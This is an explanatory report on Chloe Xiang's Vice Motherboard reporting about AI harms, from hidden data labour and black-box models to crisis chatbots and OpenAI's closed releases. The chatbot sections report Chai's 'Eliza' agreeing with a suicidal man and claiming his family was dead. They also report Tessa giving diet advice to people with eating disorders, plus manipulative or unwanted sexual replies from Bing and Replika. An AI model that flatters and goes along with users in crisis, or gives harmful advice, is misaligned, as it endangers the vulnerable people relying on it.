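# Chloe Xiang's reporting on AI risks and harms for Vice Motherboard

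## Chloe Xiang's work at Motherboard and her early stories on how AI is made

Chloe Xiang is a writer and photographer who covered artificial intelligence for Motherboard, Vice's technology section, in 2022 and 2023. During that time, OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4, and AI went from a subject for specialist reporters to front-page news. Xiang wrote mostly about what could go wrong or already had: chatbots that people in distress relied on, companies that kept their models secret, and the argument over whether AI might wipe out humanity.

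Vice started Motherboard in 2009. The site published quick news items and long investigations, and it was openly opinionated. One story on Xiang's Vice author page was headlined "Banning TikTok Is Unconstitutional, Ludicrous, and a National Embarrassment". Vice billed her as a "Motherboard writer" in *The Invisible Workforce That Makes AI Possible*, an episode of its podcast Cyber. Her earliest known AI story dates from 21 September 2022. The latest dated story on her Vice author page, about Meta's Twitter rival Threads, is from 6 July 2023. Her author pages give no start date, leaving date or formal title, so the dates of her time there are approximate. She later became a social media manager at The New Yorker and the founding editor-in-chief of Keke Magazine, according to Harvard Review's contributor's note, *Chloe Xiang*.

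### Language models and the months after ChatGPT

Many of her stories concern large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce plausible continuations. During training, the model predicts the next word in a passage (strictly the next token, which may be only a piece of a word). The training software then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next word more likely next time. After an enormous number of these predictions, the model can continue almost any text, including a conversation. Nobody writes rules of grammar or facts about geography into it, and nothing in this procedure checks whether a continuation is true. To turn the model into a chatbot, its maker fine-tunes it, or trains it further to change how it behaves, for instance on people's ratings of its replies.

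OpenAI had offered such a model, GPT-3, to developers since 2020. ChatGPT, which it released on 30 November 2022, let anyone use one for free on the web. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023. GPT-4 came out on 14 March, and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, a week later. In May, Hollywood's writers went on strike partly over AI, OpenAI asked Congress to license new models, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction. Xiang covered all three May stories as they happened.

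### How she put a story together

Xiang often started from a published research paper or another outlet's scoop. One paper was OpenAI's estimate that GPT would affect the jobs of 80% of American workers, and a Belgian newspaper report led to her story on a man who killed himself after talking to a chatbot. If there was a product, she tried it herself. For "My AI Girlfriend Charges $1/Minute and Only Wants to Talk About Sex", she signed up and described herself as one of the bot's thousand or so romantic partners. She also asked outside academics for their assessment, often Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a prominent critic of the claims companies make for language models. Finally, she put the complaint to the company.

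Vice's listing for 30 May to 6 July 2023 has twelve pieces under Xiang's name, seven of them from the first nine days. At that pace, some had to be short rewrites of the day's news. Her stories on a judge's ban on AI-generated court filings, the Grammys' rules on AI music and a Chinese borehole ten kilometres deep look like examples. Other pieces needed her own reporting. She looked into a website that advertised fake hormone pills to trans people and then vanished, and she interviewed start-ups that were using GPT-4 to spend less on human programmers. She also wrote about amateurs who jailbroke GPT, meaning they got it to produce output its maker had trained it to refuse.

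Xiang's first known AI stories were about images. "ISIS Executions and Non-Consensual Porn Are Powering AI Art", published in September 2022, covered the datasets used to train the new image generators. Bjarnason's *Image generation* lists Emanuel Maiberg as its co-author. The newsletter AI Copyright praised Xiang's reporting and pointed to a follow-up on how hard it is to opt out. Xiang had questioned LAION, the non-profit whose dataset was used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The makers of two rival generators, DALL-E and Midjourney, had not disclosed their training data. This was awkward for reporters, because the group that had published its data was also the easiest to criticise.

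### The black box

Even when the training data is public, nobody can easily tell what a model learned from it. Motherboard covered this problem in *Scientists Increasingly Can't Explain How AI Works*, which the blog Eponymous Pickle (2022) dates to 2 November 2022, four weeks before ChatGPT's release. Vice's archived copy has no byline, so this report credits the story to Motherboard. It covers Xiang's subject, but she may not have written it.

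Xiang's story opens by suggesting that neural networks are inexplicable in much the same way as our taste in ice cream. People can name their favourite flavour but cannot really say why they like it. A neural network passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic, using numbers that are learned in training rather than chosen by a programmer. Engineers then treat the result as a black box, judging it by its inputs and outputs. Given enough data about flavours and millions of people's lives, such a system could probably guess your favourite, although nobody built it for that.

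The guess matters more when it concerns a face or a chest X-ray. Models can infer a patient's race from X-rays and CT scans, and scientists did not know how. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had argued in a paper that engineers cannot understand why a system fails unless they can see how it works. He added that people who get used to unexplained answers will not notice when the answers become wrong or manipulative. Beena Ammanath of the Deloitte AI Institute said that a company takes on a risk if it cannot explain its system's outputs.

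Bender's objection was different and harder to answer. Bender told Motherboard that anyone with a set of inputs and matching outputs can train a system to produce outputs of the right type, but checking whether they are correct is much harder, and sometimes the inputs do not contain the answer. A relevant case, mentioned in Bender (2026), is systems that purport to predict from a photograph of someone's face whether that person is a criminal. If the face does not contain that information, a perfect explanation of the system's arithmetic would only show in detail how it goes wrong.

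The people Motherboard interviewed disagreed about the remedy. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, said that for many tasks black boxes are far better than models people can read, and that some gap between the two might always remain. "Maybe the answer is to abandon the illusion of explanation," he said, and to test reliability, bias and performance more rigorously, as we try to do with humans. For bias, he favoured learning from human feedback, a method OpenAI used for ChatGPT, in which people mark a model's outputs as good or bad and the model adjusts.

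Os Keyes, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, thought the problem was who gets to ask for an explanation. Developers explain what they themselves find important, and a single explanation for everyone makes sense to only one group. Keyes wanted the people a system affects to help decide what must be explained, and to whom. Ammanath also favoured fitting explanations to their audience.

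The story's best evidence supports Clune, at least in part. In the 2018 study *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face-analysis systems performed best on men with lighter skin and worst on women with darker skin. They did this by testing the systems' outputs, without needing to see inside. But a test catches only the failures that somebody thinks to look for, and Buolamwini and Gebru had to think of sorting the results by skin colour and sex together. Keyes's demand for wider participation is directly relevant to this limitation.

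The story is less reliable on the technology. It presents generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes fakes and a second learns to detect them, as the usual basis of image generators such as Midjourney. By late 2022 the field had largely moved to diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2, which learn to turn random noise into a picture in small steps. The error does not weaken the story's argument, because diffusion models are no easier to interpret.

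Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, has advanced since then. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) described how researchers now use techniques inspired by neuroscience. Researchers can find patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts, turn some of them up or down and watch the answer change. But they generally cannot fully explain why a large model produced one answer and not another. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitting that "we certainly have not solved interpretability". It also cites Dario Amodei, head of its rival Anthropic, who wrote that outsiders are right to be concerned.

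### The people behind the machine

Vice's *AI Isn’t Artificial or Intelligent* is about the workers who prepare the data for AI products, whom users also cannot see. There is stronger evidence that Xiang wrote this story. She discussed it on Vice's Cyber, and the personal site jacky.wtf (2022) preserves her December 2022 post linking to it.

Xiang began with Krystal Kauffman, who had worked for seven years on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. In one kind of job, Kauffman and others repeated the same phrase six times to train a speech system to recognise different voices. Other workers label images, mark objects in videos or filter out pornography. When a model predicts what a picture shows, training corrects it towards the label a person wrote. Much of this work goes to people in South Asia and Africa through firms such as iMerit, Sama and Alegion. Content moderators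 also help train AI, because Facebook's automatic filters learn from thousands of their decisions.

The pay figures in the story came from earlier work by others. Employees of Sama, which moderated Facebook posts for Meta, had told Time magazine that they took home as little as $1.50 an hour. Their job included watching videos of rape, murder and dismemberment, and at least two moderators were later diagnosed with mental illnesses such as post-traumatic stress disorder. One former moderator, Daniel Motaung, sued Meta and Sama in Nairobi in May 2022, accusing them of forced labour, human trafficking and union busting. In a 2021 paper, Chinasa T. Okolo of Cornell University and colleagues reported that workers at Samasource, Sama's earlier name, earned about $8 a day, while the company made $19 million in 2019. They acknowledged that $8 might be a living wage in some places, but objected to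 how the money is shared out.

Xiang's own reporting shows best in her story about a dispute on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. A client called AI Insights had posted more than 70,000 tasks, rejected all the finished work and left the platform. Under the site's rules, it could keep the work without paying. The rejections also lowered workers' approval ratings, which determine who gets the better jobs. Kauffman, who helps lead the workers' group Turkopticon, said Amazon had told those who complained that it does not step in between clients and workers.

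Amazon told Motherboard that clients reject less than one percent of tasks overall, that workers can look up a client's record before accepting a job, and that it had improved its process since the incident. The percentage may well be right, but it hardly answers the complaint, because the average across the marketplace can stay very low while one client wipes out the earnings of everyone who worked for it. Kauffman said clients can sign up under invented names, while workers must provide a social security number, a driving licence and bank details. If so, checking a client's record gives workers little protection. A second platform, Clickworker, told Xiang that mistreatment by a client "cannot happen with us" because its workers have no contact with clients. That doesn't address what a worker can do if the platform itself is at fault.

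Kelle Howson, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, explained why such disputes are rarely resolved. The worker, the platform and the client may be in three different countries. The platforms class workers as independent contractors, which puts them outside most labour law. A task takes only a couple of minutes, so an appeal takes more time than the task was worth. Workers also spend unpaid hours refreshing their screens and competing for jobs, and those in poorer countries put in more unpaid time for each paid hour.

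Xiang went further than Howson on one point, writing that tech companies hire these workers "to maintain the illusion" that their algorithms run by themselves. Howson said that hiding the workers suits the companies but could not say whether they do it on purpose, and the evidence in the story supports this more cautious view.

Towards the end, Xiang also stretched the idea of hidden labour rather far, counting as unpaid workers everyone who had solved a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that separates humans from bots, and everyone whose pictures were among the 5.8 billion images and captions used to train Stable Diffusion. Laura Forlano, a design scholar at the Illinois Institute of Technology, and co-authors wanted companies to recognise such contributions as work, let people opt in or out, and pay those who opt in. But one remedy is unlikely to serve both someone who posted a holiday photograph, whose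 complaint is about consent, and a moderator in Nairobi on $1.50 an hour, whose complaint is about wages and safety.

Companies also have a selfish reason to pay workers better. Okolo had seen bots and careless workers fill datasets on Mechanical Turk with spurious answers, and Jennifer King of Stanford University said companies will not get consistency and quality unless they pay for them.

Since then the industry has added a tier of better-qualified workers. The Pulitzer Center, a journalism non-profit, describes "AI tutors" who correct the answers of models like ChatGPT, some of whom have graduate degrees in subjects from physics to comparative literature. For the workers below them, little seems to have improved. The Social Science Research Council, drawing on a 2025 Tech Global Institute report about Asia's data workers, describes low pay, extreme job insecurity and minimal protection.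 According to Futurism, the Kenyan data labeller Ephantus Kanyugi told the news agency AFP in 2025 about spending whole days looking at dead bodies and crime scenes, with no mental health support.

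## Chatbots used by people in distress

Between January and May 2023, Motherboard reported on three chatbots that reached people in serious distress, run by a mental health non-profit called Koko, a companion app called Chai and an American eating disorders charity. AlterNet's *Widow says AI chatbot encouraged husband to commit suicide* credits the Chai story to Xiang. The surviving copies of the other stories have no byline, but she probably wrote them too. Her Chai story reuses an answer that Bender gave Motherboard about Koko, and the first eating disorders story mentions its writer's earlier interviews with researchers for the Koko one.

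### Koko's two experiments

Koko's users help one another through a chatbot on the chat platform Discord. A user describes a problem and marks the "most negative thought" in it, and the chatbot passes the post to another user, who answers. In January 2023 Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, announced on Twitter that Koko had been using GPT-3 to help write the answers. The model drafted a reply, which the helper could edit or send unchanged. About 4,000 people had received support this way, in more than 30,000 messages.

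Morris wrote that recipients rated these messages significantly higher than the ones people wrote alone (p < .001). Response times fell by half, to less than a minute. But he wrote that the approach failed when people learned that a machine had helped write the messages: "Simulated empathy feels weird, empty." The figures cover only ratings and speed, so they don't show whether anyone felt better later.

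The thread had already caused an outcry when Motherboard covered it. For *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023), Xiang tried the service, asked academics about it and put their complaints to Morris. Elizabeth Marquis, a doctoral candidate at the University of Michigan, objected that the thread mentioned neither consent nor an ethics review. Luke Stark of Western University in Ontario said researchers should not deceive their subjects without good reason. He was not surprised by the high ratings, because GPT-3 draws on many replies that therapists and counsellors have posted online. Bender asked who would be accountable for a harmful suggestion, and whether Koko was shifting that responsibility to the helpers who chose to use the AI.

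Morris replied that people had misread him. He said the messages had always carried the line "written in collaboration with kokobot", and that users learned about the bot when they joined. Readers, or at least Morris himself, began to recognise the replies that helpers had barely edited only over time. He added that Koko collected no names or email addresses, and that a university would have exempted such a study from the usual consent rules.

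If the label was there throughout, the charge of outright deception is too strong. But the label was not very informative. Users already knew the bot as the tool that sorted their posts, and few would have guessed from the label that a language model might have written the whole message. Koko also promised "real people who truly get you" on its Discord. Koko had dropped the feature by the time of the story.

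While working on that story, Motherboard found a preprint about another Koko experiment, this one on people at risk of harming themselves. Morris was happy to discuss it and called it "probably the most important work I've done in my entire career". Motherboard, which this time had found the story itself, published its investigation in March 2023 under a headline beginning "Horribly Unethical". The text is preserved on downes.ca.

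In August and September 2022, the experiment sent users of platforms such as Facebook, Discord, Tumblr and Telegram to Koko if they had posted any of more than a thousand keywords. There they saw a privacy policy and terms of service, which said Koko could use their data for research. A chatbot asked what they were struggling with. If the answer suggested danger, the chatbot asked whether the problem was suicidal thoughts, self-harm, an eating disorder, abuse or something else, and the software then randomly split people into two groups.

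One group got the number of a crisis hotline, and the other got a one-minute exercise, a series of slides made with the survey tool Typeform. The slides asked what had upset them, how they might cope and who they could talk to, and included a picture of a cat. The exercise ended with details of a hotline and a "safety plan" to save as a screenshot. Koko checked on both groups ten minutes later.

The study had 374 participants. Those who did the exercise reported a bigger drop in hopelessness and were more than twice as likely to say they had used what Koko gave them. These results are encouraging, but the second is partly due to the study's design. Using what Koko gave them meant different things for the two groups, and looking at a plan you have just written is much easier than phoning a stranger.

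Ten minutes is also a very short time in suicide prevention. Eric Perakslis of the Duke Clinical Research Institute asked whether any of the participants had gone on to kill themselves. Morris told Motherboard that Koko had looked at longer-term effects, but he gave no results. He said the usual practice of showing a hotline number involves no follow-up.

The headline came from Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, who called it "completely, horribly unethical" to try unproven methods on people who might be suicidal. An institutional review board (IRB), the committee that decides whether research on people may go ahead, would normally require informed consent, meaning that subjects are told the purpose, risks and benefits before agreeing to take part. But the IRB at Stony Brook University had classed this study as "nonhuman subjects research". Jessica Schleider, the Stony Brook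 psychologist who co-wrote the preprint, explained that Koko had designed the study, recruited the people and collected the data. Her team only analysed the results, with identifying details removed.

Schleider's answer explains the ruling but is not very reassuring. The committee had considered what happened at Stony Brook, but nothing in the story suggests that anyone independent had considered what Koko did to its users. Morris argued, more practically, that asking for further consent at that moment would make many people leave, cutting them off from help. That is a real drawback if the exercise works, but Koko could have shown everyone the hotline number first and asked for consent afterwards. When Motherboard asked whether the experiment had been transparent to its participants, Morris said he needed more time to think about it.

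Two parts of the story are overstated. To show that the data might identify people, it cites a finding that 15 demographic attributes are enough to pick out 99.98% of Americans, but it names only three that Koko's users gave: age, gender identity and sexual identity. The headline also refers to suicidal teens and a chatbot, while the story gives the participants' ages as 18 to 25. Some may have been 18 or 19, but most readers would picture schoolchildren. *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the study, uses the looser term "young people". The chatbot sorted the participants, but the exercise being tested was a fixed survey with no language model behind it. Anyone who remembered the GPT-3 story from January could easily have assumed otherwise, though the complaint about consent is just as serious either way.

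### The Belgian man and Chai

In late March 2023, the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had killed himself after talking with a chatbot for six weeks. *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) drew on the chat logs and a two-hour interview with his widow. La Libre called the couple Pierre and Claire. Pierre was a health researcher in his thirties with two young children. He had put his doctorate aside and become obsessed with climate change, which he had come to believe only technology and AI could solve. He had also become very religious. He began confiding in "Eliza", a character on the Chai app.

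La Libre's reporters noticed that the chatbot, Eliza, almost never disagreed with Pierre. Its replies became stranger as the weeks passed. In one, it wrote that his wife, Claire, and their children were dead, and in another that he loved Eliza more than Claire. Pierre began to talk of sacrificing himself if Eliza would save the planet, and according to La Libre, the chatbot did nothing to prevent his death.

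Xiang's story, Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023), followed on 30 March. La Libre had a reaction from Chai's founder two days earlier, but Xiang found out much more about the product. La Libre had written that Eliza used ChatGPT technology, but the founders, William Beauchamp and Thomas Rianlan, told Motherboard that they had started from GPT-J, an open-source model by EleutherAI. They had then fine-tuned it several times, partly on human feedback. Rianlan did not want EleutherAI to take the blame, since "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's work.

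This is the most useful sentence in the story because it suggests how the app could have ended up agreeing with a desperate man. People tend to like a companion who takes their side and seems to care, so training on their feedback would favour such replies. This could have happened without anyone at Chai wanting a chatbot that went along with despair. The founders did not say exactly what they had rewarded, though, so this is only a likely explanation.

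Beauchamp said the company had worked around the clock on a new safeguard that would put a helpful message underneath any dangerous conversation, and he sent a screenshot of it working. Xiang tried the app, as she usually did with products she covered, and it still produced very harmful content about suicide. Her story is inconsistent about how hard this was. Near the top, she writes that it took "very little prompting", but further down she writes that the tester had explicitly asked for help to die. Even if the request was explicit, the safeguard was meant for people who make such requests.

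Chai's default character shares its name with ELIZA, a 1966 program by Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. ELIZA could do little more than turn people's words back on them, so someone who typed that they were unhappy might be asked about being unhappy. People still had long, deep conversations with it, which troubled Weizenbaum so much that he began to speak out against AI. The ELIZA effect is people's tendency to attribute understanding and feeling to a program that produces conversational text, and the text today's models produce encourages this far more than ELIZA's did.

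Xiang cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot and Replika, a rival of Chai, as recent examples. Soon after Bing's chatbot launched, users reported emotional replies such as "I want to be alive" and "You're not happily married". Replika advertised "an AI companion who cares", but it sent sexual messages even to users who had said they were not interested, and Italy banned it over risks to children. When Replika restricted the erotic role play, some users who had come to depend on it suffered mental health crises, and the company brought the feature back for some of them.

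Claire was sure that Eliza caused Pierre's death, and La Libre reports that a psychiatrist who saw him from time to time felt the same. The logs are good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but not of what would have happened without it. Pierre's anxiety had begun about two years earlier. A year before his death, well before he found Eliza, Claire had urged him to go to a hospital emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no need to keep or treat him. Neither the newspaper nor the website cites an inquest or medical records. The fairest reading is that the chatbot worsened a crisis that was already under way and may well have been decisive.

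Vice worded its headline carefully, using "after talking with AI chatbot" and "widow says". AlterNet retold the story less carefully, stating as fact that the chatbot had encouraged Pierre to kill himself and that he had severe depression, a diagnosis that appears in neither La Libre's account nor Xiang's.

### The helpline and Tessa

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) had run a helpline for more than 20 years. A handful of paid staff and up to 200 volunteers answered calls and messages, and many of them had experienced an eating disorder themselves. *A Union Busting Chatbot?* (Harper, 2023) gives the workers' side. Abbie Harper and three colleagues asked for more staff and better training, and they won a union vote on 17 March 2023. Four days after the result became official, NEDA told them they were losing their jobs to a chatbot.

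NPR broke the story on 24 May. Motherboard's first article, *Eating Disorder Helpline Fires Staff, Transitions to Chatbot After Unionization*, relied heavily on NPR and Harper's account. It added comments from the union, NEDA and Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist whose team at Washington University in St. Louis had built the chatbot, Tessa. Xiang also tried Tessa, which introduced itself as a chatbot and then failed to respond to "I hate my body".

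NEDA told Motherboard that Tessa was "NOT a replacement for the Helpline". This is hard to reconcile with a recording that NPR obtained. WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* reports that, in the recording, NEDA's board chair told staff on 31 March that the helpline would wind down, with "a transition to Tessa" around 1 June. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, later said in a statement that two separate decisions might have "become conflated".

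NEDA's other denial, that the union had nothing to do with it, is more plausible. Contacts had more than doubled since the start of the pandemic, and many came from people who were suicidal or suffering abuse, whom the volunteers were not trained to help. Some waited six to eleven days for a reply. Managers also worried about legal liability and rising insurance premiums. These problems were real and predated the vote, but they do not explain why NEDA acted four days after the union became official. Harper's union filed charges of retaliation with the National Labor Relations Board. The timing is good reason for suspicion, but it does not prove a motive on its own.

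On 29 May Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, posted that NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, had told her to lose weight, count calories and weigh herself every week. All of this had helped to bring on her illness. A NEDA vice president commented that the post was "a flat out lie", then deleted the comment after Maxwell sent screenshots. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, got similar advice from Tessa. NEDA withdrew the chatbot on 30 May, two days before the helpline was due to close.

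In Vice's *Eating Disorder Helpline Disables Chatbot for 'Harmful' Responses After Firing Human Staff* (2023), Thompson told Motherboard that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa and that NEDA had seen nothing like this before. The second claim was not quite right. WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), another NPR report, said that the head of a second eating disorders charity had complained in October 2022 about Tessa's advice on "healthy" snacks. NEDA had passed her screenshots on. The Vice article wrongly dates the union drive to early May.

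Tessa gave diet advice even though NEDA had assured Motherboard only days earlier that it followed "predetermined pathways". Fitzsimmons-Craft's team had designed it to choose from replies that people had written in advance, because they did not trust AI with these patients. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran the software, upgraded its systems and added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, which let Tessa compose replies that no psychologist had seen. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson said NEDA "was never advised of these changes" and would not have approved them. According to Futurism's *We were not consulted about that, and we did not authorize that*, Rauws also said that Tessa had performed well in most cases and had told users to consult a doctor.

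So NEDA was probably describing, in good faith, a version of Tessa that no longer existed. It had also told Motherboard that 375 of the 700 women in a test rated Tessa 100% helpful. Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, point out that nobody can assume such results still hold after a software upgrade. They also doubt that Tessa was ever purely scripted, because its makers had described a "proprietary AI algorithm" that helped it deliver "nuanced responses".

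A script would not have made Tessa safe. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) described problems with the design more than a year before the scandal. In one exchange from the team's research, a user gave not eating as a "healthy eating" goal, and the chatbot congratulated them. Pre-written replies keep a chatbot from inventing diet tips, but they don't help it detect when a user is in danger. Tessa had failed to respond to "I hate my body" in Motherboard's test, which hinted at this weakness.

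### Lawsuits and laws since 2025

Xiang's Belgian story contrasted Chai with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained not to present itself as a being with emotions. ChatGPT has still been linked to similar cases. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, died by suicide in 2025 after getting advice from ChatGPT. The Straits Times reports in *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) that a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026 over her daughter's death.

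In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old. His family's lawyers say he had no history of mental health problems before ChatGPT persuaded him that life was suffering. The other two plaintiffs survived, and say that months of conversation drove them into psychosis. The group expects the three cases to join other suits against OpenAI that a San Francisco court is handling together. These are allegations, and they raise the same question about cause as Pierre's death. But in court, lawyers can demand company documents and cross-examine experts, which no reporter could do in 2023.

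People in crisis keep turning to chatbots. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh et al., 2025) notes that some say they have replaced their therapists with general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot. Its co-authors include Schleider, who had worked on the Koko trial.

American states have begun to legislate. California's new law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, is named after Adam Raine. Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows his mother, Maria, holding his photograph at an event that day. Lecher reports that the law limits how long minors can talk to a chatbot and requires operators to alert parents if the chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act could be held liable. OpenAI supported the law.

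New York followed on 28 October with a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that it bars chatbots for minors from pretending to be human or encouraging self-harm, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told LaCasse that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. Chai's "emotional, fun and engaging" model would have been a good test of that distinction. But protections for minors would not have covered Pierre, who was in his thirties, or Koko's subjects, who were at least 18.

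## OpenAI's secrecy, its commercial turn and its call for licences

OpenAI disclosed much less about its models than Chai's founders, who told Motherboard which model they had started from and how they had modified it. Between February and May 2023, Xiang wrote five stories about OpenAI, its investor Microsoft and the power the two companies were gaining. A surviving copy of the earliest story has her byline, and Vice's author pages list the other four under her name.

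### The promises of 2015

On 24 February 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a blog post called "Planning for AGI and beyond". He wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do roughly everything a human mind can, would benefit all of humanity. Four days later, in *OpenAI Is Now Everything It Promised Not To Be*, Xiang (2023) compared this with what the company had said at its founding.

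Altman, Elon Musk and other technology investors started OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit, so that its research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It planned to encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and to share any patents with the world. In 2018 OpenAI wrote in a new charter that it expected to need "substantial resources". In March 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" company, whose investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and Microsoft soon invested $1 billion.

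OpenAI also published less and less. In 2019 it held back its model GPT-2, citing "concerns about malicious applications". Critics called this a publicity stunt, and OpenAI later released the model. It never released GPT-3, but licensed it exclusively to Microsoft and let everyone else use it only as a service. Xiang also cited the journalist Karen Hao, who had spent three days at OpenAI and found that competition and the need for money were eroding its ideals. Xiang concluded that speed and profit now drove the company.

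OpenAI had a case for both changes. Large models need more computing power than its donors would pay for. Its founders had announced $1 billion in pledges, but the non-profit collected only about $130 million in donations. OpenAI also argued that a company can cut off people who misuse a model it runs as a service, but can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Altman admitted in his post that OpenAI had misjudged how much money it would need and had been wrong to plan on releasing everything.

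Xiang mentions these reasons in her article but doesn't really answer them. She doesn't ask how else a non-profit could have paid for GPT-3, or what people might have done with it if anyone could download it. She also misread one reason as "a stated bias toward helping large companies". OpenAI had written nearly the opposite, that the cost of large models made it "hard for anyone except larger companies to benefit from the underlying technology", and it offered the paid service as a way for smaller businesses to use them.

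Xiang also got some of the history wrong. She wrote that OpenAI shed its non-profit status in 2019, but the non-profit stayed in charge of the new company. She also wrote that OpenAI released GPT-2 after three months, but that was a smaller version. The full model came out in November 2019, nine months after the announcement, and OpenAI said then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That statement would have helped Xiang's argument, since it suggests that OpenAI had been too cautious, at least about GPT-2.

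The article is strongest on the gap between OpenAI's public promises and its conduct, and later evidence makes that gap look wider. In 2024, during a legal fight with Musk, OpenAI released an email that its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had sent in January 2016. Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as AI advanced and that it was fine not to share the science, and Musk replied "Yup". So within a month of the launch, the founders privately had a much narrower idea of openness than the public did. Musk's reply also undercuts his complaint in February 2023, reported by Fortune (2023), that the company he had named "Open" AI was now closed and chasing maximum profit.

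In October 2025 OpenAI restructured again, turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. It removed the cap on profits, and investors now hold ordinary shares. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the corporation and the power to appoint the corporation's directors.

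The restructuring removed the cap, the last formal limit on what investors could earn, and so supports Xiang's account of OpenAI's commercial turn better than anything she could cite in 2023. It is less clear whether the non-profit still controls the company. Altman says it will continue to guide the company. Catherine Bracy, founder of the non-profit TechEquity, expects the company to act only for its investors and considers the foundation a powerless charity arm. The only serious test so far supports Bracy's view. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman, but almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days.

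### GPT-4's closed release

Two weeks after Xiang's article, OpenAI launched GPT-4 with a 98-page technical report. The report left out the model's size and design, the hardware and computing power, the training data and the training method, as Vice reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy*. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Offering a model as a service without publishing its weights, data or technical details is known as a closed release.

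Sutskever defended the decision in several interviews. He told The Verge that nearly everyone at OpenAI had worked on GPT-4 for a very long time and that many companies wanted to do the same. He also said "we were wrong" to have been open in the early days. He told Fortune (2023) that the secrecy was primarily about competition, which weakens the safety argument. A recipe for a stronger model might help a reckless developer, but it is hard to see the danger in publishing how many hours people spent rating GPT-4's answers. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Motherboard that OpenAI had left out those hours and the emissions from training. She also said that, as a scientist, she found it hard to rely on results that nobody else could verify.

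The most specific objection came from Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI, a company that makes maps of large datasets. A model picks up the slant of the text it learns from, so anyone deciding where not to use it needs to know what that text was. For GPT-3, OpenAI had at least disclosed that it filtered a huge crawl of the web by favouring pages that resembled those Reddit users had shared and voted for. Outsiders could therefore ask whose votes had counted, and Schmidt (2023), in *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, wondered about those of r/the_donald, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters. OpenAI disclosed too little about GPT-4 for outsiders to ask even that question.

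Schmidt went too far in writing that OpenAI's choices made it "impossible" to know the model's biases. Anyone with access can compare its answers about different groups of people, much as Buolamwini and Gebru tested face-analysis systems without seeing inside them. But testers who can't see the training data have trouble finding the cause of a bias. They also can't tell whether a model did well on an exam because it is capable or because the questions were in its training data.

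The story left out OpenAI's statement, quoted in Weights & Biases' *GPT-4 Marks New Era Of Closed-Source AI*, that it was "committed to independent auditing" and planned to share more technical details with third parties. OpenAI would choose those third parties itself, but the story should have mentioned the offer in fairness to the company. The story also wrongly said that Microsoft no longer had a dedicated responsible AI team. Microsoft had cut its ethics and society team but kept its Office of Responsible AI.

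Schmidt suspected that OpenAI was also hiding its training data to make itself harder to sue. Artists had sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, after finding their pictures in its public training data. Secrecy probably did make suing OpenAI harder, but authors and The New York Times still sued it later that year, and the newspaper's lawyers got to search its training data under confidentiality rules. The public still can't search it. In May 2024, *OpenAI*, an assessment by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave GPT-4 zero for explaining how OpenAI had chosen its data sources.

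Outsiders have been able to inspect more since August 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Anyone can download them, change them and study their inner workings. The release is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's prediction in 2023 that, in a few years, everyone would find it obvious that open-sourcing AI was unwise. OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed, and it did not release the training data for these two, so outsiders still can't answer Schmidt's question about whose text shaped them.

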